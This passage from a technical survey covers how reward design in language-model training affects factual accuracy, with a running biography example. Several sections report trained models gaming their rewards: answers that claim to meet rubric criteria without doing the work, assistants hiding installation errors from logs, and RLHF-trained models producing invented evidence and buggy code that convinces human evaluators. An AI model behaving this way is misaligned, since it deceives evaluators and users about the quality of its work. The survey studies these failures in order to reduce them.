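The researchers measured honesty on the cases where the true answer was the one that needed proof, and counted a run as collapsed if the model gave that answer at most 20% of the time. In the mathematics task, this meant attempting at most 20% of the problems. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Six of the seven combinations had a ratio between 0.60 and 0.95 at which every run collapsed.

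Runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 sometimes recovered, because training also improved the model's proofs. In four logic-puzzle runs that started at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their proof success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which brought the ratio above 1.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a random reward for honest answers, given at the model's original success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better proofs did not increase it. Below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker did not.

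The collapsed models still had information about whether the statement followed from the facts, but they no longer gave the answer that information supported. Before training, the team had fitted a simple classifier to detect this from one model's internal activations. In ten collapsed versions of that model, the classifier still scored a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

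Rewarding proof more heavily taught the two code models to call programs buggy too readily. At a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

In a biography, a remark about Varga's reputation corresponds to the unproven answer and a date to the proven one. This evidence is only an analogy, because the models had to choose one answer, whereas a biography can contain both a date and a remark. The two compete only if space is limited or each extra claim adds less preference reward than the last.

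Recovery may also be harder in biographies. On the logic puzzles, the success rate of proofs rose by about 12 points at a ratio of 0.95, with about 11 points from better proofs and one from avoiding difficult cases. A policy without a search engine can't learn Varga's birthday through more training. It would probably have to raise its success rate by dropping doubtful dates, which leaves more room for remarks that nobody checks.

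### Earning credit by claiming to be correct

Some unchecked claims are about the answer itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models to answer science questions using rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good answer should contain. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, decided whether each answer met each criterion.

One policy was first trained to imitate a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize the score. During reinforcement learning, it then increasingly described a good answer instead of writing one. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it said that it had presented the derivation, that its argument was factual and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks. Another policy's answer, which included actual formulas, scored 0.648.

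After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade those answers, with instructions to give no credit for mere claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other policy had begun by writing its own answers and learning to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

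Some of the drop may have come from stricter grading. The researchers regraded only flagged answers, so the other policy's steady score doesn't show how ordinary answers would score under the new instructions. Still, the flagged answers lost about 0.57 points on average, and the published example contains no derivation.

The original judge also made the habit hard to correct through training. By step 600, it gave full marks to all eight sampled answers on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric score gave GRPO no basis for favoring one answer over another, although penalties for excessive length could still make their rewards differ.

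Changing the instructions to the larger model did not solve the problem. In another run, Wang and colleagues asked it to write a complete answer without telling it to maximize the score. The policy that learned from it began to produce outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the policy told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and again received full marks. A rule for detecting such instructions flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers by step 896, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

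This evidence is only analogous, because the reward had no factuality checker. Adding one might not have helped, because a checker that extracts claims about people, places and events could easily ignore a sentence stating that the answer is factual, and an LLM judge might still reward it. A biography of Varga might similarly include the phrase "according to museum records" without naming a record. We can only infer whether policies learn to write such phrases under a merged reward.

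### Raters who see only part of what happened

Human raters also miss things. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes feedback from people who see only part of an AI system's behavior. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. A user who sees a clean log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure. If the user assumes that the installation succeeded, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

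In their model, the rater considers everything that could have happened given what is visible, and scores the average:

perceived value = average true value, weighted by the rater's beliefs.

Training then increases the perceived value. The rater's overestimation error is the amount by which the perceived value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each error is zero when it doesn't apply.

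Suppose a true claim about a medal adds 1 point to the value of Varga's biography, a false one subtracts 2, and leaving medals out changes nothing. A rater who can't check the claim but thinks it is 80% likely to be true gives it a perceived value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and so prefers the version with the medal. If the policy invented the medal, the claim's true value is −2 and the overestimation error is 0.4 − (−2) = 2.4.

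Suppose a true detail from the parish register is also worth 1 point, but the rater thinks it is only 50% likely to be true. Its perceived value is −0.5. The policy could add a long account of how parish registers work, which would raise the rater's belief to 90% but lose 0.3 points for wasting the reader's time. The perceived value would rise to 0.4, while the true value would fall from 1 to 0.7.

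Lang and colleagues call gains like the one from the invented medal deceptive inflation, because they increase the rater's overestimation. They call the long explanation overjustification, because the policy gives up some real value to make a better impression. They prove that when raters always see the same thing in the same situation, a policy that maximizes perceived value is either truly optimal or shows at least one of these faults.

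The proof assumes that the rater doesn't know how the policy behaves. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average. In the medal example, a rater who learned that half of such medals were invented would lower the perceived value to −0.5 and prefer the version without one. The theory also has a single evaluator, whereas a merged reward has two, which miss different errors. The claim that falsehoods will collect where the rater can't judge them and the checker doesn't cover them is therefore an inference.

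In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model with a reward based on human judgment makes its wrong answers more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a task-specific reward model or a general one based on people's choices between chatbots. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

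In a second task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The training reward was based on only the two simplest tests for each problem, to simulate a hurried human tester. The full set, which averaged 34 tests, was used to determine whether a program was correct.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
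| Human error rate before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval of wrong answers (points) | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row includes only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects more persuasive errors rather than a change in which questions were counted. On the reading task, trained models used the invented and selective evidence mentioned earlier, as well as consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite containing errors.

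The programming result is the closer match for a merged reward because the two simple tests act as a checker and the remaining tests cover what it misses. The reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as well as people's judgments correlated with one another (0.63). Optimizing the reward improved what evaluators saw without making the programs much more reliable.

These experiments directly support the claim that training can increase approval of wrong answers. They are indirect evidence about merged rewards, because the question-answering rewards had no factuality penalty and programs are not long factual answers. The evaluators also had tight time limits, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters. Evaluators with more time might have caught some of the errors, while stronger models might have hidden others better.

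### Measuring confidence on both sides of the gap

None of these studies separately measures how confidently a policy states checked and unchecked claims in long answers. The sentence-filter experiment comes closest, but it did not count hedges or the false claims in skipped sentences.

A suitable experiment would train three copies of one policy with reinforcement learning on the same merged reward. The checker would check every claim from the first copy and skip all remarks about reputation from the second. It would skip claims from the third at random, in the same proportion as for the second. Annotators would then label the claims as they would for a gap map, without knowing which copy wrote them.

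The random copy is the important comparison because its checker is just as incomplete, but the policy can't predict the omissions. If policies exploit predictable gaps, the second copy should make more false remarks without hedging than the third and give more accurate dates. If incomplete checking only weakens the penalty, the two copies should be much the same.

The experiment would need only a moderate sample. Suppose 30% of the flatly stated remarks are false in the random copy and 40% in the copy with the predictable gap. Annotators would need to check about 350 remarks from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because errors tend to cluster within an answer.

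## Reducing the preference model's reward for unsupported confidence

Only the preference reward can discourage false confidence in claims that the checker never tests. Developers can repair that reward by correcting the comparisons in the reward model's training data, removing the effect of length and style on its scores, tying stated confidence to the quality of the answer, or lowering scores on topics where the policy has limited knowledge.

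A crude fix would penalize every date and every unhedged sentence, including the correct ones. Two dates in Varga's biography illustrate what a better fix must do.

### Two dates that need different rewards

Suppose that most of the web pages about Varga say she joined the museum in 1924, and that the policy gives this year in nine of ten sampled biographies. No page gives her birthday, and the ten biographies give eight different ones, including 14 March 1891. A good preference reward would rank the possible wordings like this:

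| Rank | Joining the museum | Birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "She joined the museum in 1924." | "Her date of birth is uncertain." |
| 2 | "She probably joined the museum in 1924." | No mention of a birthday |
| 3 | No mention of the year | "She may have been born on 14 March 1891." |
| 4 | "She joined the museum in 1921." | "She was born on 14 March 1891." |

The hedged birthday ranks below no birthday because it still gives the reader an invented date.

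A reward model without a search engine can't look up either date, but it can learn how often a kind of date is correct. Suppose people compare biographies with and without a date, research it, and choose the version with the date only when it is true. If a share p of the dates is true, the Bradley-Terry reward that best fits their choices changes by

log(p / (1 − p))

when an answer includes the date. For dates that are 90% accurate, this is a gain of 2.2. For dates that are 30% accurate, it is a loss of 0.85. The reward model would then favor dates for well-documented people and penalize them for obscure ones, as long as it can tell the two groups apart from the text.

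### Correcting the training pairs

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* proposes F-DPO, which applies the label swap described earlier to pairs whose chosen answer is the false one. It also gives extra weight to every pair with one true and one false answer.

GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. To get more contrasting pairs, a language model also rewrites correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. The final dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000, only the rejected answer is false, in 15,000 both answers are factual, and in 10,000 both are false.

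The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (m − λd)).

Here m measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, on a logarithmic scale. The value of d is 1 if only the rejected answer is false and 0 otherwise, so the other pairs get the ordinary DPO loss. In the main experiments, the margin λ is 100.

The margin keeps training focused on the true-against-false pairs. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence fades as the policy learns it. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the update starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when m reaches 30. With a margin of 100, the weight starts at almost 1 and is still 0.999 when m is 30. Margins between 50 and 100 may have given similar results because a weight can't exceed 1.

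The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini graded as hallucinated on held-out prompts.

| | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | Swapped labels only | Margin only | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
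| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

In four of the five models, the margin helped more than swapping labels, and combining the two worked best. F-DPO also lowered the rate for Llama-3.2-1B, from 43.2% to 30.0%. For Gemma-2-2B, it raised the rate from 9.8% to 11.6%, though ordinary DPO raised it more.

These gains hardly carried over to AlpacaEval, where no model's rate changed by more than two points. Six of the seven models had started below 5%, so they had little room to improve. Still, Qwen3-8B improved most on the held-out prompts but got slightly worse on AlpacaEval, where its rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The held-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, which may explain part of the difference. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so the results don't depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading. On these questions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's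 accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

F-DPO's labels are a poor fit for biographies. Under the labeling instructions, GPT-4o-mini must count an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable. The short Varga biography, with its uncertain dates, could therefore get the same label as the long one with eight invented claims. F-DPO would then neither swap the pair nor add a margin, and training would still favor the long answer. Because each answer gets only one label, an answer with one error in 20 claims is also treated the same as an answer with eight.

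The rewritten answers pair true statements with false ones. Training on them teaches the policy to prefer the correct year, 1924, to the incorrect one, 1921, but not to leave out a birthday rather than invent one.

F-DPO suits a developer who already trains with DPO on fairly short answers, where one label describes the whole answer well. For biographies, labels based on individual claims would be safer, with labeling instructions to count an honest "uncertain" as factual.

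### Taking length and style out of the reward

*ODIN* (2024) changes the reward model itself. Instead of one number, it produces a quality score Q and a length score L, and it learns from ordinary preference pairs by applying the usual loss to their sum. A second loss,

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length,

pushes L to follow the number of tokens in the answer and Q to ignore it. Reinforcement learning then uses only Q.

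ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Its evaluation compared the policies' win rates at each answer length, because an LLM judge may also favor long answers. At similar lengths, ODIN's policies generally did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when that training included a length penalty or capped the reward. Strengthening the KL term limited length but also kept the policy close to its starting model and lowered its scores.

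Removing length's effect on the reward can also remove the reward for correct detail. The reward model in the earlier example adds 0.3 for each fact and nothing for extra words. If every fact takes six words, the reward rises by 0.05 per word. Subtracting that trend leaves no reward for a six-word fact and deducts 0.3 for six words of padding. ODIN's training is more flexible than a subtraction, but it has the same problem whenever facts and length rise together. It also can't distinguish 1924 from 14 March 1891, since both dates add a few words.

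ODIN calculates the correlation between length and reward over batches of answers to different prompts, so the correlation could be zero even if the reward model favored long biographies and short replies to simple questions. A developer should therefore repeat the matched-edit test on biographies afterwards. ODIN is the right choice if that test shows padding alone raises the score, but if only specifics raise it, the problem is not length.

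Bharadwaj and colleagues use matched pairs to reduce a reward model's bias toward several features at once. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate a feature such as jargon or length, and the rewritten version becomes the rejected answer in a new training pair. They then fine-tune an existing reward model on both these pairs and ordinary ones. After fine-tuning, the model disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and its overall performance on RewardBench held steady.

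The gap between how often the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell further, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But the gap would be zero if a reward model and a group of raters each picked the jargon-heavy answer half the time, even if they disagreed on every pair. The repaired reward models chose the exaggerated version at a rate closer to people's, but still made different choices on about a third of the pairs.

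Vagueness is one of the five repaired features, and correcting it could make fabrication worse, because training against vague answers favors specific ones. Specific answers help someone asking how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes, but the same training could also raise the reward for an answer that invents a birthday for Varga.

The label on such a pair should depend on whether the evidence supports the specific answer, so that answer should win for the date of joining the museum and lose for the birthday. These pairs take longer to make because someone has to research each date, but a developer who has run matched-edit tests already knows how to make them. Training prompts must differ from test prompts, or the reward model may simply learn the test.

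### Matching stated confidence to the quality of an answer

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favored high confidence scores even on bad answers, and they designed two repairs for training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model:

1. Take preference pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one, and add an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10.
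2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
3. Fine-tune the reward model to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one.
4. Train the policy against the repaired reward model, with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence score.

The loss in step 3 adds two terms of the usual Bradley-Terry form:

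−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, scores the remaining text, and compares the result with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = r + w × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the reward for the text without its confidence score, s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is 2. The policy earns more by stating high confidence when its answer is above average and low confidence when it is below average.

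The table shows average results for Llama-3-8B on six sets of questions, which it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The separation score is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the quality of general chat and technical answers.

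| | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Separation score | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 54.1% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| MT-Bench | 8.00 | 8.05 | 7.87 |
| Arena-Hard | 14.6 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

Both methods lowered the calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but the separation score hardly changed. This suggests that the models mostly became less confident about everything, including their correct answers. Results varied by setting, though. When Mistral-7B reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, PPO-M raised its separation score from 0.52 to 0.60.

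A version for DPO separated right answers from wrong ones better. On the same six sets, Mistral-7B's average separation score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and its calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs left the separation score at 0.54, so the gain came from the confidence scores rather than the extra pairs.

All three methods score an answer by preference instead of truth. Suppose the running average is 1.5 and the two Varga biographies have their original preference rewards, 2.5 for the long one and 1.0 for the short one. With a stated confidence of 0.9, PPO-C gives the long biography 3.3 and the short one 0.6. With a stated confidence of 0.1, it gives them 1.7 and 1.4. The policy is therefore rewarded more for expressing confidence in the long biography's inventions and doubt about the accurate short one.

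Another weakness of PPO-C's formula is that, when w = 2 and the stated confidence is zero, the adjusted reward equals the running average whatever the answer contains. A policy could therefore get that reward on a difficult question without producing a good answer. When w is above 2, a worse answer would get a higher reward at zero confidence.

Newer methods compare confidence with correctness. Tan and colleagues show why such methods must also reward correct answers. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model only to state accurate confidence, its accuracy fell almost to zero, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also trained the model on questions with some of the source material removed, using the formula described earlier, which gives a point for correctness and weights the confidence penalty by k. With k = 1, accuracy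 was 63.2% on easy questions and 20.3% on hard ones, about the same as when training rewarded correctness alone. With k = 2, it fell to 53.0% and 9.6%.

For long answers, Tan and colleagues point to a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and rewards the score according to whether the sentence is judged correct. This would let a policy express high confidence in 1924 and low confidence in a birthday. But the method rewards only calibration, so a policy could in principle write a false sentence with almost no confidence and lose almost nothing. To discourage this, a developer would need to add a reward for true sentences.

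These repairs make the most sense for products that ask for or display a confidence score. Leng and colleagues trained and tested numerical scores, so their results don't show that a policy would learn to write "probably" where a claim is uncertain.

### Lowering scores on unfamiliar topics

Reward models also give scores to claims about facts they haven't learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that these scores depend on how the unfamiliar examples in training were labeled. In one experiment, they trained reward models to score correct answers to trivia questions as 1 and wrong answers as 0. The models' scores for other unfamiliar answers drifted toward 1 if all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, and toward 0 if they were all wrong.

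Scoring an unfamiliar claim too high does more harm than scoring it too low. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues used a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so stating a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. If 30% of the birthdays a policy states are correct, each one should lose 1.5 points on average. A reward model that scores them as if 80% were correct gives each one 1.0 point instead, and training then leads the policy to state more of them. If the reward model scored them too low, the policy would only leave them out.

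To avoid overestimates, the team trained the reward model on answers from a model with the same gaps in its knowledge:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model, here Llama-2 7B, to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Sample its answers to a set of prompts.
3. Score them with FActScore.
4. Train a reward model on those scores, starting from the same pretrained model.

The sampled answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The comparison reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Those answers included true facts that Llama-2 7B didn't know, so the comparison model learned that unfamiliar claims often deserve high scores.

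| Share of facts that were true | Fine-tuning only | Ordinary reward model | Cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

These reward models predicted factuality scores, so we can only infer that the recipe would also repair a preference reward. The Bradley-Terry calculation supports this inference. If a stronger model writes the dates in the comparisons and 80% are correct, adding a date raises the reward by 1.4, even when the labels are carefully researched. If only 30% of the policy's own dates are correct, that reward would train it to invent dates. With comparisons between the policy's own answers, adding a date would instead lower the reward by 0.85.

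A developer who is already collecting new comparisons should draw them from the policy being trained, include plenty of obscure subjects and give raters time to research them. This helps most when a matched-edit test shows that the reward model gives true and false dates for obscure people about the same score. A cautious reward model still can't distinguish an invented detail from a true one recorded in a parish register.

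### Whether caution removes correct detail

The main objection to all these repairs is that a policy could become more accurate by making fewer claims and hedging the rest. Whether it does depends on how precisely the repair targets guesses. The table uses the earlier example values, 0.010 for stating a claim and 0.004 for hedging it, and assumes that the factuality checker tests neither date. The rewards for the targeted repair are also invented.

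| | Stating 1924 / hedging it | Stating the birthday / hedging it | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.010 / 0.004 | 0.010 / 0.004 | Stating both |
| Deduct 0.008 from every plain date | 0.002 / 0.004 | 0.002 / 0.004 | Hedging both |
| Deduct only from unsupported dates | 0.010 / 0.004 | −0.004 / −0.002 | Stating 1924 and omitting the birthday |

The flat deduction makes the policy hedge a year it gets right nine times out of ten, and it still rewards a hedged birthday. The objection therefore applies to penalties on all dates or all confident wording, and partly to ODIN, which can remove the reward for facts along with the reward for length.

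Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a more targeted repair can keep correct detail, because they counted true and false facts separately. At every level of familiarity, the policy trained with the cautious reward model produced at least as many true facts as the fine-tuned model, and far fewer false ones. Its answers became less informative on unfamiliar subjects. When prompted about *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model produced a description of a yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy, while the cautious policy's answer was only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. FActScore provided both the training scores and the final counts, so independent fact-checking might show a smaller gain.

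The results for F-DPO don't settle the question. On held-out prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated F-DPO's answers as more helpful than the starting model's in all seven cases, but helpfulness grades don't measure the number of correct details. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B's helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00.

A reward model that can recognize the kind of claim but not whether it is true will inevitably discourage some true claims. If a policy gives birthdays for 100 obscure people and 30 are correct, a reward that discourages all such birthdays removes 70 errors and 30 truths. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the answers are used, but a developer can measure the effect by running the matched-edit test on both kinds of date before and after the repair. Stating 1924 should still raise the score by about as much as before, and adding an invented birthday should no longer raise it.

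## Choosing a rule for combining the two rewards

Even a repaired preference reward will sometimes favor an answer that the factuality checker scores lower. The rule for combining the two rewards then determines how much a reader's approval can make up for a false claim.

### Five rules applied to the two biographies

A developer can combine the rewards in at least five ways:

- A weighted sum adds the two rewards, so the policy can trade factuality for preference at a fixed rate.
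- Separate preference pairs give DPO one set of pairs chosen for preference and another chosen for precision. The balance depends on how many pairs each set contains and how often they conflict.
- A pass condition gives the same low score to every answer that fails the factuality check and ranks the rest by preference.
- A preference floor gives that low score to answers below a minimum preference reward and ranks the rest by precision.
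- A constraint with an adjustable weight asks for the highest preference reward that keeps average precision at or above a target. Training raises the weight on precision while the average is below the target and lowers it while the average is above.

The experiments described below test sums, pairs and pass conditions. For the floor and the constraint, the comparison rests on arithmetic alone.

The table applies each rule to the Varga biographies. The short one has a preference reward of 1.0 and a precision of 1.00, and the long one has 2.5 and 0.60.

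| Rule | Short answer | Long answer | Favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, precision weight 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | Long |
| Weighted sum, precision weight 5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Short |
| Separate pairs | Chosen for precision | Chosen for preference | Depends on the pairs |
| Pass if all claims are supported | 1.0 | Fails | Short |
| Pass if half the claims are supported | 1.0 | 2.5 | Long |
| Preference floor of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Short |
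| Preference floor of 1.5 | Fails | 0.60 | Long |
| Constraint: average precision of 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Short, three times in four |

Most of these rules can favor either biography, depending on the number the developer picks. A minimum precision is easier to defend than a weight. Few people could say whether precision deserves a weight of 3 or 4, but a museum can say whether it would accept a biography with only 60% of its claims supported.

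If factuality is a pass condition, every failing answer must score below every passing one. Multiplying a failing answer's preference reward by 0 doesn't guarantee this, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. A false answer would score 0 and beat a true answer with a preference reward of −0.5.

Under a preference floor, a preference score above the minimum adds no reward. If a single sentence stating that Varga was an illustrator met the minimum, it would receive the same reward as the short biography, and the policy would gain nothing by mentioning the museum or the grasses.

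The constraint adjusts its own weight after each training step:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − average precision),

with a minimum of zero. Suppose the weight starts at 1, the step size is 0.5 and the policy always writes the long biography. Precision is then 0.3 below the target, so the weight rises by 0.15 a step and passes 3.75 after 19 steps. The short biography now earns more, average precision rises above the target, and the weight starts to fall. It ends up hovering around 3.75 while the policy writes a mixture of the two.

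That mixture meets the target on average but still contains long biographies with many invented details. If the target is averaged across many subjects, accurate answers about Marie Curie could also offset inaccurate ones about someone obscure like Varga. A developer who cares about accuracy on obscure people needs a separate target for them, with its own weight.

None of the five rules compensates for errors the checker misses. The biography described earlier, with 12 true claims and three invented ones that the checker never extracts, has a measured precision of 1.00 and might have a preference reward of 2.3. It would then beat the short biography under a weighted sum, a strict pass condition or the constraint, and at least tie with it under a floor. The choice of rule affects only how strongly training discourages errors that the checker can find.

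### How spread changes a reward's weight

A reward's effective weight is its coefficient multiplied by its spread among answers to the same prompt. The table shows four sampled biographies of Varga, with a coefficient of 1 for both rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Fairly long | Long | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
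| Plain sum | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 | |
| Sum after normalizing | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.06 | |

The long biography has the higher plain sum because the preference reward varies nearly four times as much as precision. Normalizing each reward before adding, by subtracting its group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation, gives the two rewards equal influence, and the short biography then scores slightly higher. Here, normalizing has the same effect as raising the weight on precision to 3.8. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation after adding the rewards, which rescales the total without changing their relative influence.

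In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a model to write texts of thousands of words. They had separate rewards for length, writing quality and format, and worried that the one with the largest numerical scale would dominate the average. They therefore normalized each reward within its group of sampled answers before averaging them. Their writing reward was not meant to judge detailed factual accuracy, so the work shows how to balance rewards on different scales but doesn't test a factuality penalty.

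Normalizing within each group can magnify trivial differences. If four biographies of Marie Curie contain 24, 20, 20 and 17 claims, with one error each, their precision ranges only from 0.94 to 0.96. After normalization, the longest scores about +1.4 and the shortest about −1.4, so the policy would earn a large factuality reward just for writing more. This gap is slightly larger than the one between the short and long Varga biographies.

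Dividing each reward by a fixed spread, measured over many prompts, avoids this problem. But the spread changes during training, so a developer has to keep measuring it. As a policy becomes more accurate, its answers may differ less in precision, and the factuality score then loses influence. A judge's verdict can lose influence in the same way. A 0-or-1 verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the policy wins half its comparisons, but only 0.22 when it wins 95%. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt. At a 95% win rate, all four would win 81% of the time, and in those cases the verdict would have no effect on training.

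A developer can also transform the preference reward so that each further gain counts for less. One option is log σ(r − r₀), the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that raters would prefer an answer with score r to a reference answer with score r₀. With the short Varga biography as the reference, the long one's advantage shrinks from 1.5 to 0.49. The precision weight then has to exceed only 1.2, rather than 3.75, to favor the short biography.

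This transformation also caps the advantage at 0.69, however much raters like an answer. With a precision weight above 1.73, that advantage can't make up for a 0.4 drop in precision. A plain weighted sum has no such cap, so a high enough preference reward can always outweigh an answer's errors.

### A weighted sum of precision, detail and a judge's verdict

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of a weighted sum matter. Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

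F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of extracted claims. J is 1 if the LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
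|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

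Adding the detail bonus to precision raised both precision and detail, so these results don't fit a simple trade-off between the two. The damage from less relevant claims appeared only in the win rate. A developer who tracked only the two factuality measures would have picked the policy with the lowest win rate.

Adding the judge lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by nearly 11 points. The two rewards seem to have conflicted very little in this experiment, probably because the judge mainly discouraged irrelevant claims rather than encouraging invented ones. The training judge was Llama-3.1-8B itself, while GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the gain carried over to a stronger judge. The judge did not remove all filler. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward, they found irrelevant claims in over a third of biographies.

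With the judge present, increasing the detail bonus brought back the conflict. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 supported claims and six unsupported ones, and the win rate fell below 50%. Precision hardly changed, because about 70% of the added claims were supported, close to the rate for the existing ones.

The effect of the smallest bonus is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, increasing the number of supported claims from 30 to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while differences in precision are likely to be many times larger. Small, consistent rewards can add up over training, but some of the gap between the second and third rows may be variation between runs.

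Results also varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. The policy trained on precision and the judge won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, a set of questions about concepts and objects. It won only 47.1% on the hard questions in the FACTORY benchmark, even though its precision on them had risen from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2.

### Rewarding detail that belongs in the answer

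If a reward gives a bonus for every supported claim, an answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes earns as much for a claim about immigration law as for a fact about him. Li and colleagues instead use a checklist of verified facts for each question, with unimportant ones filtered out. Their recall reward is the share of the checklist that an answer covers correctly. Their checklist precision is the share of attempted items that the answer gets right. Their truthfulness reward is the average score a small model gives to all the answer's claims.

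The team varied the weights on these three scores while training Qwen2.5-14B. The preference reward had a weight of 0.1. The table shows recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and win rates against the starting model.

| Recall / checklist precision / truthfulness | FActScore precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate | FACTORY win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.8% | 0.661 | | |
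| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.695 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
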